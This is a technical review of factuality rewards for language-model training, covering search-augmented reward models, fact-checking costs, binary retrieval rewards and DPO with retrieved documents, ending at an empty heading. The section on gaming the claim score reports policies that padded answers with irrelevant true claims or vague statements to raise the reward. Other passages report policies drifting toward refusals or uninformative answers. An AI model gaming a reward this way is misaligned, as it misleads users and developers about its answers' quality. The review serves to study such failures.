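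Ye and Benton measured success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which required around 100,000 graded answers. For the stories, training with a scorer that had received no expert grades achieved 8% of that policy's improvement before further training made the stories worse. Starting the scorer with 3,000 grades and adding 1,500 every 500 steps achieved about 80%, while starting with 20,000 and adding 10,000 every 800 steps achieved the full improvement. For the research plans, 3,000 initial grades and 1,500 more every 250 steps were enough for the full improvement.

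It isn't clear how much of this came from retraining the scorer. The experiment has no run in which the scorer learned from the first batch of grades and then stayed frozen, so the benefit of renewed judgements can't be separated from the benefit of having expert grades at all. The team also ran each method only once or twice. In addition, a language model's preferences may be easier for another language model to learn than a human expert's preferences would be.

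The content of the judgements also mattered. In the story task, the team trained another scorer on the expert's numerical scores alone, without the written feedback. Each retraining made it agree with the expert again, but within 200 steps the policy's reward was again rising while the expert's score fell. The scorer trained on the full feedback could go much longer between updates. How often developers need new judgements therefore depends on how well the scorer keeps agreeing with the expert as the policy changes. Ye and Benton give only a rough guide to the interval, reporting that results were similar across reasonable choices.

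## Reward models that use search engines and other tools

Between retrainings, an ordinary reward model can draw only on its weights and the text it is scoring. In *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) criticised this reliance on static representations stored in the weights. Such a model has no access to current events, may accept invented facts, and is weak at arithmetic and at languages with little training text. Human labellers can use a search engine or a calculator when a question is hard, and Li and colleagues built a reward model called Themis that can do the same.

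### One judgement, step by step

Themis starts from Vicuna-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It keeps the language model's ability to write text and adds a layer that produces a score. One of the team's examples asks what the weather was like in New York on 24 June 2023. To score the answer "Sunny", Themis goes through five steps:

1. Thought: the model writes a sentence about whether it needs a tool, and which one.
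2. Action: it writes a call to the weather tool, with the city and the date.
3. Observation: the tool returns "Sunny", and this result joins the text that the model reads.
4. Rationale: the model writes a short comparison of the answer with the result.
5. Reward: the scoring layer reads everything so far and produces a number.

Two losses train these steps together. The usual Bradley–Terry loss trains the score, while next-token prediction teaches the model to write thoughts, tool calls and rationales. The training set has 13,604 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. GPT-4 wrote the tool calls, the rationales and many of the bad answers, and people ran the tools.

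The team also tested whether the score depends on what the tool returns. They took items that Themis had judged correctly and reversed the tool's result, so that the weather tool returned "Raining" and "Sunny" became the wrong answer. Accuracy fell only slightly. Themis's scores evidently depend on the tool's output, so a false search result could make them wrong.

### Exact tools and open-ended searches

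Li and colleagues trained Themis on a mix of items for all seven tools, and trained a plain Vicuna-7B reward model on the same questions and answers. The table shows how often each model scored the good answer higher.

| Tool the item calls for | Plain reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% |
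| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Several tools in sequence | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| All items | 75.6% | 93.3% |

The large gains come from tools that return one exact result, such as a date or the output of a program. The two tools that return passages for the model to interpret helped little or not at all. Wikipedia search added less than a point, and on the Google items Themis scored 7.5 points lower than the model with no tools. Much of the average gain also comes from translation, where the plain model scored 34%, far below the 50% it would get by guessing.

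Li and colleagues attribute the Google result to the data, which they say was hard to learn from because it came from varied sources, especially Reddit, and overlapped with other domains. Their results give this explanation some support. When they trained both models on the Google items alone, Themis scored 76.1% and the plain model 65.1%. Adding the other items helped the plain model and hurt Themis, although the search engine was the same. A 33-billion-parameter version of Themis recovered to 73.7% on the mixed data, roughly level with the plain 7-billion-parameter model.

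In two later tests on other data, Themis did about as well as guessing. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured 48.0% to 49.5% across several datasets. They say their own set-up may have been at fault and note that Themis's code tool needs test cases that ordinary preference pairs don't include. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, ran the released model on three standard benchmarks and got between 50.2% and 52.0%. The 93.3% should therefore be read as a result for questions like those in the training set, not as evidence that adding tools makes a reward model better in general.

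### Adding checks to a preference score

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary reward model unchanged and adds separate checks to its score. The system, RewardAgent, has a router, two checkers and a final step that adds up the results.

The router is a language model that reads the prompt and decides which checkers to run. One checker handles hard instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword. It extracts each instruction from the prompt, writes a short Python program to test it, and runs the program on the answer. The other checker handles facts. The total is

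reward = λ · (preference score) + w₁ · (fact check) + w₂ · (instruction check)

with a term left out if the router didn't choose that checker. Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1.0. Say a polished answer with the old tax threshold has a preference score of 0.7, and a plainer answer with the new threshold has 0.5. If the fact checker gives them 0 and 1, the totals are 0.7 and 1.5, and the plainer answer wins. The outcome depends on the scale of the preference score. With a reward model whose scores run from −10 to 10, a fact check worth at most one point would rarely change the winner.

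To reduce the number of searches, the fact checker investigates only the claims on which the two answers disagree. It lists these claims, writes queries about them, gathers evidence and scores both answers. But it doesn't look up mistakes that both answers contain. Once a policy gives the old threshold in every answer, comparing its answers with one another won't correct the error.

The evidence can come from Google or from the checker's own language model, which generates it from what it learned in training. Peng and colleagues compared the two sources on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers contain subtle errors, on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, and on their own new benchmark for hard instructions. The overall scores in the table are averages over all three.

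| Language model in RewardAgent | Test | Own knowledge | Google search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench, normal | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench, hard | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Overall | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench, normal | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | RM-Bench, hard | 53.5% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | JudgeBench | 52.9% | 55.2% |
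| Llama 3 8B | Overall | 63.2% | 62.5% |

Both versions beat ArmoRM, the reward model inside them, which scored 56.5% on its own. But live search lowered the overall score slightly in both. The team suggests that the retrieved pages contained noise or irrelevant material, and leaves a detailed analysis to future work.

That explanation is reasonable, though the overall difference is too small to prove that search does harm. The instruction benchmark suggests how noisy the scores are. With GPT-4o mini, switching to Google raised accuracy on one group of 133 pairs from 69.2% to 80.5% and lowered it on another group of 47 from 78.7% to 68.1%, even though a search engine is little help in counting words. The drop on JudgeBench is harder to dismiss as noise. At the least, search brought no overall benefit on these tests.

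In another experiment, the team replaced RewardAgent's fact checker with a single request for a score from the same language model. Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 54.0% on RM-Bench and from 68.2% to 52.9% on JudgeBench. The full checker in this comparison used GPT-4o mini's own knowledge and no outside source, so the benefit came from the procedure of finding the disagreements and settling them. A developer could therefore get a large gain in accuracy from RewardAgent and still have a scorer with no information from after its language model's training cutoff.

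Routing mattered more than the source of evidence, at least for the weaker model. When the team always ran the appropriate checker instead of leaving the choice to the router, the Llama version's JudgeBench score rose from 52.9% to 73.1%. The GPT-4o mini version gained only about two points.

Peng and colleagues also used the Llama version, without search, to label a policy's own answers for DPO. The policy scored 54.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, before training. It scored 51.6% after training with labels from ArmoRM alone, and 55.3% with labels from the Llama version. The added checks mostly just prevented the loss of factual accuracy that ArmoRM's labels caused.

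### Training a judge to search

Themis imitated tool calls that GPT-4 had written, and RewardAgent follows a fixed procedure. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge, OpenReward, that instead learns by trial and error to search. It reads a question and two long answers, reasons in writing, and can pause to query Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv, or the medical literature in PubMed. The results are added to the text, and the judge either searches again or names the better answer. Its instructions tell it to stop searching after two failed attempts.

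The team trained it with GRPO, sampling five judgements of each pair and rewarding each one as follows:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) + λ · (1 if the verdict is correct and the judge chose the right tool, otherwise 0)

With λ set to 0.5, the judge receives a reward of 1.5 for a correct verdict with the right tool, 1 for a correct verdict without it, and 0 for a wrong verdict, however well it searched. When the team rewarded only the verdict, the judge guessed without searching, and its accuracy dropped. When they rewarded the choice of tool even after wrong verdicts, it searched far too much. Rewarding the choice of tool only when the verdict was correct avoided both problems.

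OpenReward, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, picked the right answer in 93% of the Wikipedia pairs, 90% of the science pairs and 91% of the medical pairs. Its average of 91.3% is far higher than the averages of much larger models, with or without tools.

| Judge | Average without tools | Average with tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
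| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 54.2% | |
| RM-R1, further trained on OpenReward's data | 68.0% | |
| OpenReward (7B) | | 91.3% |

How the team made the pairs gives several reasons to doubt that searching explains the whole gap. A language model read a document and wrote a question about it. It then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without, and the team counted the answer written with the document as the better one. The team made about 27,000 training pairs and the 2,000 test pairs this way.

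A judge can therefore score well by learning to recognise answers written with access to a document. In one pair printed in full in the paper, an answer opens with a statement that "the provided information" doesn't cover the topic and that the writer will rely on their own knowledge, which a judge can spot without searching. One pair can't show how common such clues are, but RM-R1's result suggests that they matter. This judge reasons in writing and has no tools, yet further training on the same 27,000 pairs raised its average from 54.2% to 68.0%, which accounts for 14 of the 37 points between the original RM-R1 and OpenReward.

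The other 23 points can't all be credited to search either, because RM-R1 was trained differently. The four large models allow a cleaner comparison because each was tested with and without tools, and tools raised their scores by 2 to 9 points. But nobody had trained them to use these tools, so their gains may understate how much a trained judge benefits from searching. Training OpenReward from scratch with the search results blanked out would give a much better estimate.

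The labels may also be part of the problem. On the medical pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools chose the answer labeled as better only 33% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 36%. These are capable models, and they may be choosing fluent but unsupported answers, as the team would expect. But answers tied closely to one document may also often be less useful, in which case OpenReward has accurately learned a questionable preference.

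OpenReward's advantage nearly disappears on tests with other kinds of pairs. It scored 77.7% on RewardBench, against 78.5% for RRM-7B, a judge of the same size without tools. RewardBench consists mainly of chat, safety, mathematics and code, and Wikipedia contains little that would help with those. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons of chat answers, OpenReward scored 79.4% against RRM-7B's 77.7%. It was trained on far fewer pairs, though, with 27,000 compared with RRM-7B's 420,000.

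Hu, Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a sample judgement about foreign influences on Romanian culture. OpenReward searched Wikipedia, found a passage on Slavic influences that agreed with one of the answers, and chose that answer mostly because it was more detailed. It might well have chosen the same answer without the passage. Reversing the search results, as the Themis team did, would show how often the verdict depends on the evidence.

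A search tool does not guarantee recent information. OpenReward searches a copy of Wikipedia saved in 2018, which would support the wrong answer about a tax threshold that changed in 2020.

### What a check costs

Long answers take a lot of work to check because they contain many claims. SAFE, a fact-checking method, splits an answer into single claims and looks up each one. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EAVer* that SAFE can need 13 calls for one claim: two to prepare the claim, five to write queries, five to the search engine and one for the verdict. In their tests, SAFE made about 107 searches per answer.

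EAVer checks a whole answer as a single task. It lists the claims, groups those about the same person, thing or event, and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group as a whole and writes a short note on what it found, which it can reuse for related claims. Claude Opus 4.8, which could see the correct labels, produced 1,447 worked examples of this procedure to train smaller models.

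The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, where people labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. The F1 score is the average for the two kinds of claim. False support is the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepted. The search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one.

| Checker | Searches per answer | F1 | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |
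| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| SAFE, with GPT-4.1 | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE, with GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

GPT-4.1 alone had a higher F1 score than any of the four search methods built around it (two of which are in the table), although three of the four accepted fewer unsupported claims. On the second benchmark, all four methods scored 2 to 4 points higher than GPT-4.1 alone. These comparisons are rough because the methods divide answers into claims differently and the scores cover only the claims that match the human list.

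When Zheng and colleagues removed EAVer's confidence rule, searches per answer on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.7, but the F1 score fell from 74.1 to 72.2. EAVer's verdicts were least accurate, at 67%, on claims it had rated with medium confidence, compared with 80% for low confidence and 85% for high. The team attributes this to the vague queries that half-familiar claims produce. A search about whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation a year later, which are easy to confuse. Claims with rare names or technical terms produce narrower queries and better evidence.

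EAVer also uses DPO. To make the preference pairs, the team took judgements with sufficient evidence but the wrong verdict, and corrected only the verdict. The chosen and rejected texts then differ by a few words, and the loss counts only those words, so the preference label applies only to the mistake. With one base model, the extra training lowered false support on the second benchmark from 38.5% to 34.2%.

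Even so, EAVer with Qwen3-8B accepted 36% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on the other. A policy trained against it would still earn reward for many of the claims it made up.

A reduction in searches this large could determine whether developers can use such a checker during training at all. The online DPO run by Guo et al. used about 256,000 samples. Checking them all would take about 27 million searches at SAFE's rate and about 800,000 at EAVer's. If searches ran one after another and took half a second each, SAFE would need nearly a minute per answer and EAVer under two seconds, not counting the time the language model spends reading and writing. You et al. point out that computational demands compound when later checks depend on earlier results, and that the delay limits the use of such judges in reinforcement learning.

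Another way to save is to search before training starts. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, gather passages about each question, rewriting the query until nothing new turns up, and extract the facts that a good answer should contain. They mark each fact as vital or merely useful. During training, a 4-billion-parameter model only has to check which facts appear in an answer, and the reward is

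reward = (total weight of the facts present) / (total weight of all the facts)

with part of the weight for a fact that is partly present. If a vital fact had a weight of 1 and a useful one 0.5, an answer with the new tax threshold but not the date it took effect would earn 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The searching happens once per question, however many answers the policy writes. The small checker performed about as well as one with more than 200 billion parameters.

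This method is faster than searching live, but its list of facts is only as current as the search that produced it. Ma and colleagues' system guards against some stale evidence by discarding passages whose dates don't fit the question. For a question about the iPhone 17's camera, for example, it discards pages from before the phone's release. However, the formula doesn't penalize false statements outside the list.

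### When a search improves the verdict

Findeis and colleagues tested whether a judge benefits from search. They had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each of 100 prompts, then changed one to three names, numbers or dates in one of the answers. The judge had to pick the unaltered answer. GPT-4o with a simple prompt chose correctly 63% of the time, and adding a fact-checking tool raised this to 81%. With a more elaborate prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tool and 80% with it.

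A better prompt therefore gave the simple judge most of the benefit of search. GPT-4o already had many of the relevant facts, such as details of the Leaning Tower of Pisa's design, but it didn't use them until the prompt made it commit to its own answer. The results for RewardAgent were similar. Comparing a bare judge with an elaborate system that uses search doesn't separate the effect of search from the effect of better prompting, so developers should improve the prompt before testing whether search is worth adding.

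Simply giving GPT-4o, the judge, access to a search engine and a code interpreter didn't noticeably improve its judgments on any of the four datasets tested, and it made the model less likely to give its verdict in a usable format. Its judgments improved only with a procedure that chose the tool that suited the answers, ran it in set steps and passed on the results.

Running code helped much more than searching did. On difficult programming problems, GPT-4o with the elaborate prompt picked the correct program only 38% of the time. GPT-4 wrote the incorrect programs, and the judges seemed to favour its style. Running the programs raised accuracy to 72%. On easy programming problems, where the judges were already more than 97% accurate, the same tool lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code pipeline added noise, and a judge that is nearly always right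 has little room to improve.

Tools can also lead a judge to compare answers on the wrong criterion. The team inspected 30 wrong verdicts on general chat and safety pairs and found that the judge had used an unsuitable tool in 9 of them. In some of these, it fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one instead of the refusal.

A small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) suggests that web search can hurt stronger models most. Four models estimated numerical quantities with and without search. Search made the estimates worse overall, and Claude Sonnet's typical error grew by 140%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four at the low effort setting used, seemed to benefit, but its improvement wasn't statistically significant. The experiment didn't test models as judges, but a judge that looks up a figure also risks replacing an accurate figure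 it remembers with one from a poor source.

A survey by You et al. found "no uniform agentic advantage" when it compared five judges that use tools or several cooperating models with three ordinary reasoning judges. The best of the five, TIR-Judge, which runs code, had the top score on RM-Bench at 83.7%, ten points ahead of the best ordinary judge, but was a point behind on JudgeBench. The survey notes that these benchmarks use fixed pairs of answers and only partly test the ability to find missing evidence. They therefore can't show how useful search would be for judging answers about recent events, such as an election held last week.

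Searching is most likely to help when the judge can't answer correctly from its training, a reliable source has the answer, and the judge has a tested procedure for deciding what to search for. Recent facts meet the first two conditions better than most of the questions in these studies. A rule like EAVer's, which skips the search when the model's confidence is high, is also most likely to fail on recent facts, because a model can give an outdated tax threshold with high confidence if the threshold changed after its training. For prices, office-holders and legal limits, it would be safer to search regardless of the judge's confidence and to check the date of the source.

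## Training against retrieved documents, and whether it teaches new facts

Most experiments on tool-using scorers measure how often the scorer is right, not what a policy learns from it. The policy could learn the facts in the documents or only how to avoid contradicting them. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward based on saved web pages and measured what changed in the models' answers.

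### One verdict for the whole answer

The team started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two open models that reason in writing before they answer. The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 selected those whose answers contain checkable facts. The reward works like this:

1. Before training, the team searches Google for each prompt, using the answer recorded in WildChat as the query, and saves up to ten web pages. It drops prompts with fewer than three pages.
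2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with the passages and looks for contradictions.
5. The answer's reward is 0 if there is a contradiction and 1 if there is none.

Chen and colleagues call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer with one wrong date and twenty correct facts scores 0, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. A statement that the passages don't cover doesn't lower the score, and "I don't know" scores 1 because it contradicts nothing.

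GRPO converts each of the eight rewards into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no training signal for that prompt.

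The policy writes new answers at every step, but the saved web pages and the checker's weights are frozen. If a saved page listed the old tax threshold, the checker would score an answer with the new one 0. If none of the saved pages mentioned the threshold, it would score both the old and new figures 1.

### The same checker, offline and online

Chen and colleagues also trained policies with VeriScore, an existing method that, like SAFE, checks each claim in an answer separately. Their score was the share of claims that the evidence supports.

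For the DPO run, the starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team paired the two with the largest difference in VeriScore, provided that their lengths differed by less than 10%. For the online run, GRPO used the VeriScore of the policy's latest answers as the reward. Both runs used the same claim-checking method and saved pages, so neither had better or newer information, which makes the comparison between static and dynamic signals unusually fair.

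The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Long-form hallucination is the share of claims that are wrong, averaged over two tests, one of which asks for biographies. Short-form hallucination is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to answer "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures general chat quality.

| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
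|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Offline DPO, pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Online GRPO, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |

Online training with VeriScore lowered long-form hallucination by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for DPO, but it did far more damage to chat quality. The team had planned to stop any run that lost more than 10% on a general benchmark. It stopped the online VeriScore run at 1,000 steps, about half the usual length, but the final policy had still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score.

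Chen and colleagues attribute DPO's smaller gain to its stored answers. Even the better answer in a pair often contains errors, and the pairs don't change as the policy does. But the two runs also used different losses, and the online policy may simply have moved further from the reference model. Tang and colleagues controlled for this distance in their experiments by comparing policies at the same KL divergence, but the two runs here were not matched that way.

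On the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, DPO lowered long-form hallucination by 7.5 points and the AlpacaEval score by 2.1, while online VeriScore training lowered hallucination by 19.3 points and the AlpacaEval score by 3.3. Online training removed far more errors with only a slightly larger drop in AlpacaEval, so worse chat answers don't seem to fully explain its advantage.

The binary reward did best on both measures of hallucination and left AlpacaEval scores almost unchanged. No DPO run used the same reward, because for many prompts the starting model's answers all scored 0 or all scored 1, which leaves no pair to train on. The binary reward's lead over DPO therefore combines the effects of online training and a different reward.

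The reward in the last row included no factual check. A language-model judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and training on its ratings made long-form hallucination worse. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

### How the policy gamed the claim score

A score based on the share of supported claims can rise without any error being corrected. An answer with six correct claims and four wrong ones scores 60%. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 80%, although the four errors remain. Replacing specific statements with obvious ones can also raise the score, because "taxes vary with income" is much less likely to be wrong than a specific tax figure.

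Chen and colleagues found that the policy trained on VeriScore added correct information that nobody had asked for and wrote general statements in place of useful detail. Padding doesn't help under the binary reward, because an answer with four contradictions still scores 0 after the policy adds ten true claims.

The team tried three intermediate designs to find out which part of the binary reward mattered:

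- VeriScore turned into a pass or fail at 50% still favoured certain writing styles and lowered general quality.
- Counting every claim that the evidence didn't contradict, including unsupported ones, led the policy to write correct but less relevant statements.
- Asking the whole-answer checker for a rating from 0 to 10 led the policy to adopt styles that the checker overrated.

Judging the whole answer strictly worked better than any of these, but its weakness is that a very short answer rarely contradicts anything. In one test with the KL coefficient β at 0.001, the policy wrote brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. Useful content does not raise the reward, so the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model has to preserve it.

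### What the policy learned

In the biography test, Qwen3-8B averaged 30.0 claims per biography before training with the binary reward and 13.6 afterwards. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5 because the policy had learned which of its statements to leave out.

The results on the short questions show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues report how many questions the policy answered wrongly and how accurate it was when it answered. These figures are enough to calculate how many of every 100 questions it answered correctly, answered wrongly or did not answer. PopQA contains questions about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

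| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA | After | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA | Before | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA | After | 44 | 28 | 28 |

On PopQA, the policy gave about two fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones after training. That is better for most users, but it isn't new knowledge. When the team told the policy to make its best guess instead of declining, accuracy was only slightly higher than before training, at 20.6% versus 20.2% on PopQA and 48.8% versus 48.2% on GPQA.

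These tests can't rule out that the policy learned a few facts about its training prompts, because the questions in PopQA and GPQA are about other things. This is unlikely, though, since only the checker is given the web pages. The policy receives a verdict of 0 or 1, at most one bit of information, so it can learn a new fact only if it happens to write that fact first.

Suppose the policy would write the new tax threshold in one answer out of 10,000. Training went through the prompts up to four times with eight answers each time, so the probability that the right figure appears in any of a prompt's 32 answers is about 0.3% at most. "I don't know" earns the same reward as the right figure and is much easier to find by sampling.

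Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give a reason for caution about how well the method carries over to other models. They trained several models with each reward and evaluated them with a version of VeriScore that also counts an answer's correct claims, up to a target number. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 over five tests before training, 65.2 after training on VeriScore and 65.8 after training with the binary reward. Llama 3.1 8B improved much more, from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward.

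The different measure doesn't explain the flat result for Qwen3-8B. If correct claims per biography had stayed near 8.7 while wrong ones fell to 5, this score would have risen too, for example from about 35 to 51 with a target of 20 correct claims. With the binary reward, Luo and colleagues found that it rose only from 39.9 to 40.1 on biographies. Their training data or settings may have differed, but the reward evidently doesn't always produce the improvement.

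### Rewards that improve recall

A different reward can make a policy answer more questions correctly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions without writing out reasoning, and removed every test question about the same fact as a training question. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on three sets of factual questions.

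| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 63.5 | 5.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers | 29.5 | 62.4 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the policy's own correct answers, renewed during training | 36.7 | 65.2 | 5.5 |
| Offline DPO | 30.5 | 64.4 | 5.1 |
| Online GRPO | 46.4 | 69.9 | 4.7 |

GRPO improved accuracy on Natural Questions by 16 points, while DPO on stored pairs barely changed it. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to both using newly generated answers and contrasting right answers with wrong ones, since neither offline DPO nor fine-tuning on newly generated correct answers did nearly as well. Across three models and four tests, including Natural Questions and PopQA, the average relative improvement was about 27%.

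The training questions didn't cover the test facts, so the policy can't have learned them there. It must have become better at retrieving facts already in its weights. To check this, the team sampled up to 256 answers per question from each model. One or two answers from the trained policy were as likely to include the correct one as 16 or 32 from the starting model. With 256 answers each, the two models were almost equally likely to include it. Training had mostly taken correct answers that the starting model rarely gave and made them the most likely ones.

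Facts that the starting model produced more often were more likely to become its main answer after training. On test questions that the starting model got wrong, the trained policy answered correctly about 52% of the time if the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the starting model's 128 samples, and 6% to 13% of the time if it had never appeared. Some answers that never appeared may still have been in the model's weights, because an answer with a true probability of one in 500 has a 77% chance of being absent from 128 samples.

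The SimpleQA results fit this account. The starting models answered only about 4% to 5% of the questions correctly, so there were too few correct answers to reinforce, and no training method helped much.

*KARL* shows how strongly the treatment of refusals affects the outcome. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with three rewards:

| Reward for correct / declined / wrong answer | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
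|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Depends on whether the policy can answer | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

With the first reward, guessing can raise the reward but never lower it, so the policy stopped refusing. With the second, the policy often began refusing too early. Many groups of sampled answers contained only wrong answers and refusals, and in those groups GRPO always favours refusing. In some runs the policy came to refuse every question, so all its answers earned the same reward and it stopped learning.

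The last reward depends on whether any of the sampled answers is correct. If at least one is, both wrong answers and refusals earn −1. If none is, a refusal earns 1. The reward for the same "I don't know" can therefore change as the policy improves, which makes the reward dynamic, but the reference answers that define correctness are static. Training starts with a stage in which part of the data uses the first reward, so that the policy improves its recall before it learns when to decline.

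Theory doesn't set a firm limit on what a reward can teach. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final answer, any training method may need exponentially many reward checks in the worst case to improve much on the starting model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows.

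If a model had to learn a tax threshold that could be any whole number up to 100,000, it might need tens of thousands of guesses with a checker that only accepts or rejects each one, but at most 17 with a checker that answers "higher" or "lower". The factual rewards in these experiments only accept or reject. A developer who already knows the threshold would also have little reason to make the model guess it when they could put it in the training text.

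### Putting the documents' text into the preference pairs

When a model uses retrieved documents to write the chosen answer in a preference pair, DPO trains the policy on text that may contain facts absent from the policy's earlier training data, so the policy doesn't have to generate those facts itself before it can be trained on them.

In *RACE-Align*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for 5,000 questions about traditional Chinese medicine. A search tool retrieved material on each question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used that material to write a chain of reasoning and then the chosen answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, wrote the rejected answer and its reasoning without the retrieved material. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the chosen answers and then ran DPO on the pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and five people with a background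 in the field rated answers to 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy, Gemini (out of 10) | Accuracy, people (out of 5) | Richness and insight, people (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| After DPO as well | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The final model's answers were richer than the starting model's and made more use of the field's own ways of reasoning, but they were less accurate in both sets of ratings. Yan and colleagues nonetheless list accuracy among the improvements. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced accuracy, and DPO then recovered much of the loss.

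The experiment can't show how much the documents contributed. Different models wrote the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO could have trained the policy to prefer Gemini's style. The team also didn't test whether the policy retained particular facts from the retrieved material.

An earlier experiment separates the two uses of documents more clearly. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies, with 500 people for training and 183 for testing. In one DPO run, the model wrote the chosen answers with retrieved documents and the rejected answers without them. In another, it wrote every answer without documents, and the researchers used FActScore, a tool that checks claims against outside evidence, to sort the answers into chosen and rejected.

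| Model | Share of claims correct | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Starting model with documents when it answers | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on answers written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, chosen answers written with documents | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |

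The answers written with documents were the most accurate in the experiment, but DPO on them produced the least accurate policy. This policy made 11 more wrong claims per biography than the model fine-tuned on the same kind of answer, and slightly fewer correct ones. It seems to have learned to include a lot of detail without having the facts about the people in the test. Ranking the model's own answers gave a small improvement because the outside evidence affected only which answers were chosen, and the model already had the facts in those answers.

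Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should build factual training data from the model's own answers. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than it did after the standard procedure, and it followed instructions about as well.

### Why unfamiliar facts can do harm

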